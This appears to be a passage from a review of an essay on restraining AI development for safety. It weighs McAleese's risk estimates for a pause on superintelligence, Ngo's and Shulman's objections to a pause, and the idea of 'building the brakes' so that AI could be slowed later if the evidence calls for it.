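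If the danger from AI is small, a public campaign to slow or stop it could do a different kind of harm, by making people wait longer for medicines and other benefits, including help against other threats. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year adds only about 0.003 percentage points of risk from causes such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other future dangers at about 8% this century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lets alignment researchers lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.083 points. McAleese expects them to lower it by one point, but if the true figure is 0.01 points, the delay increases the total risk.

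People can repeal a mistaken law more easily than they can make developers forget a discovery. But a worldwide ban might require powers that governments would be reluctant to give up, and Ngo worries that campaigners for a pause don't reliably recognise strategies that could lead to dictatorship. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objects that the public's willingness to pause is limited and would do more good if used later, but Ngo is sceptical.

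*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for "building the brakes", or giving society the option to slow AI if stronger evidence shows it needs to. If the forecasts are wrong, preparing to stop does less harm than stopping at once, because people keep AI's benefits until they use the brakes. Preparing still relies on a forecast, because the brakes are useful only if the evidence arrives before it is too late to stop.
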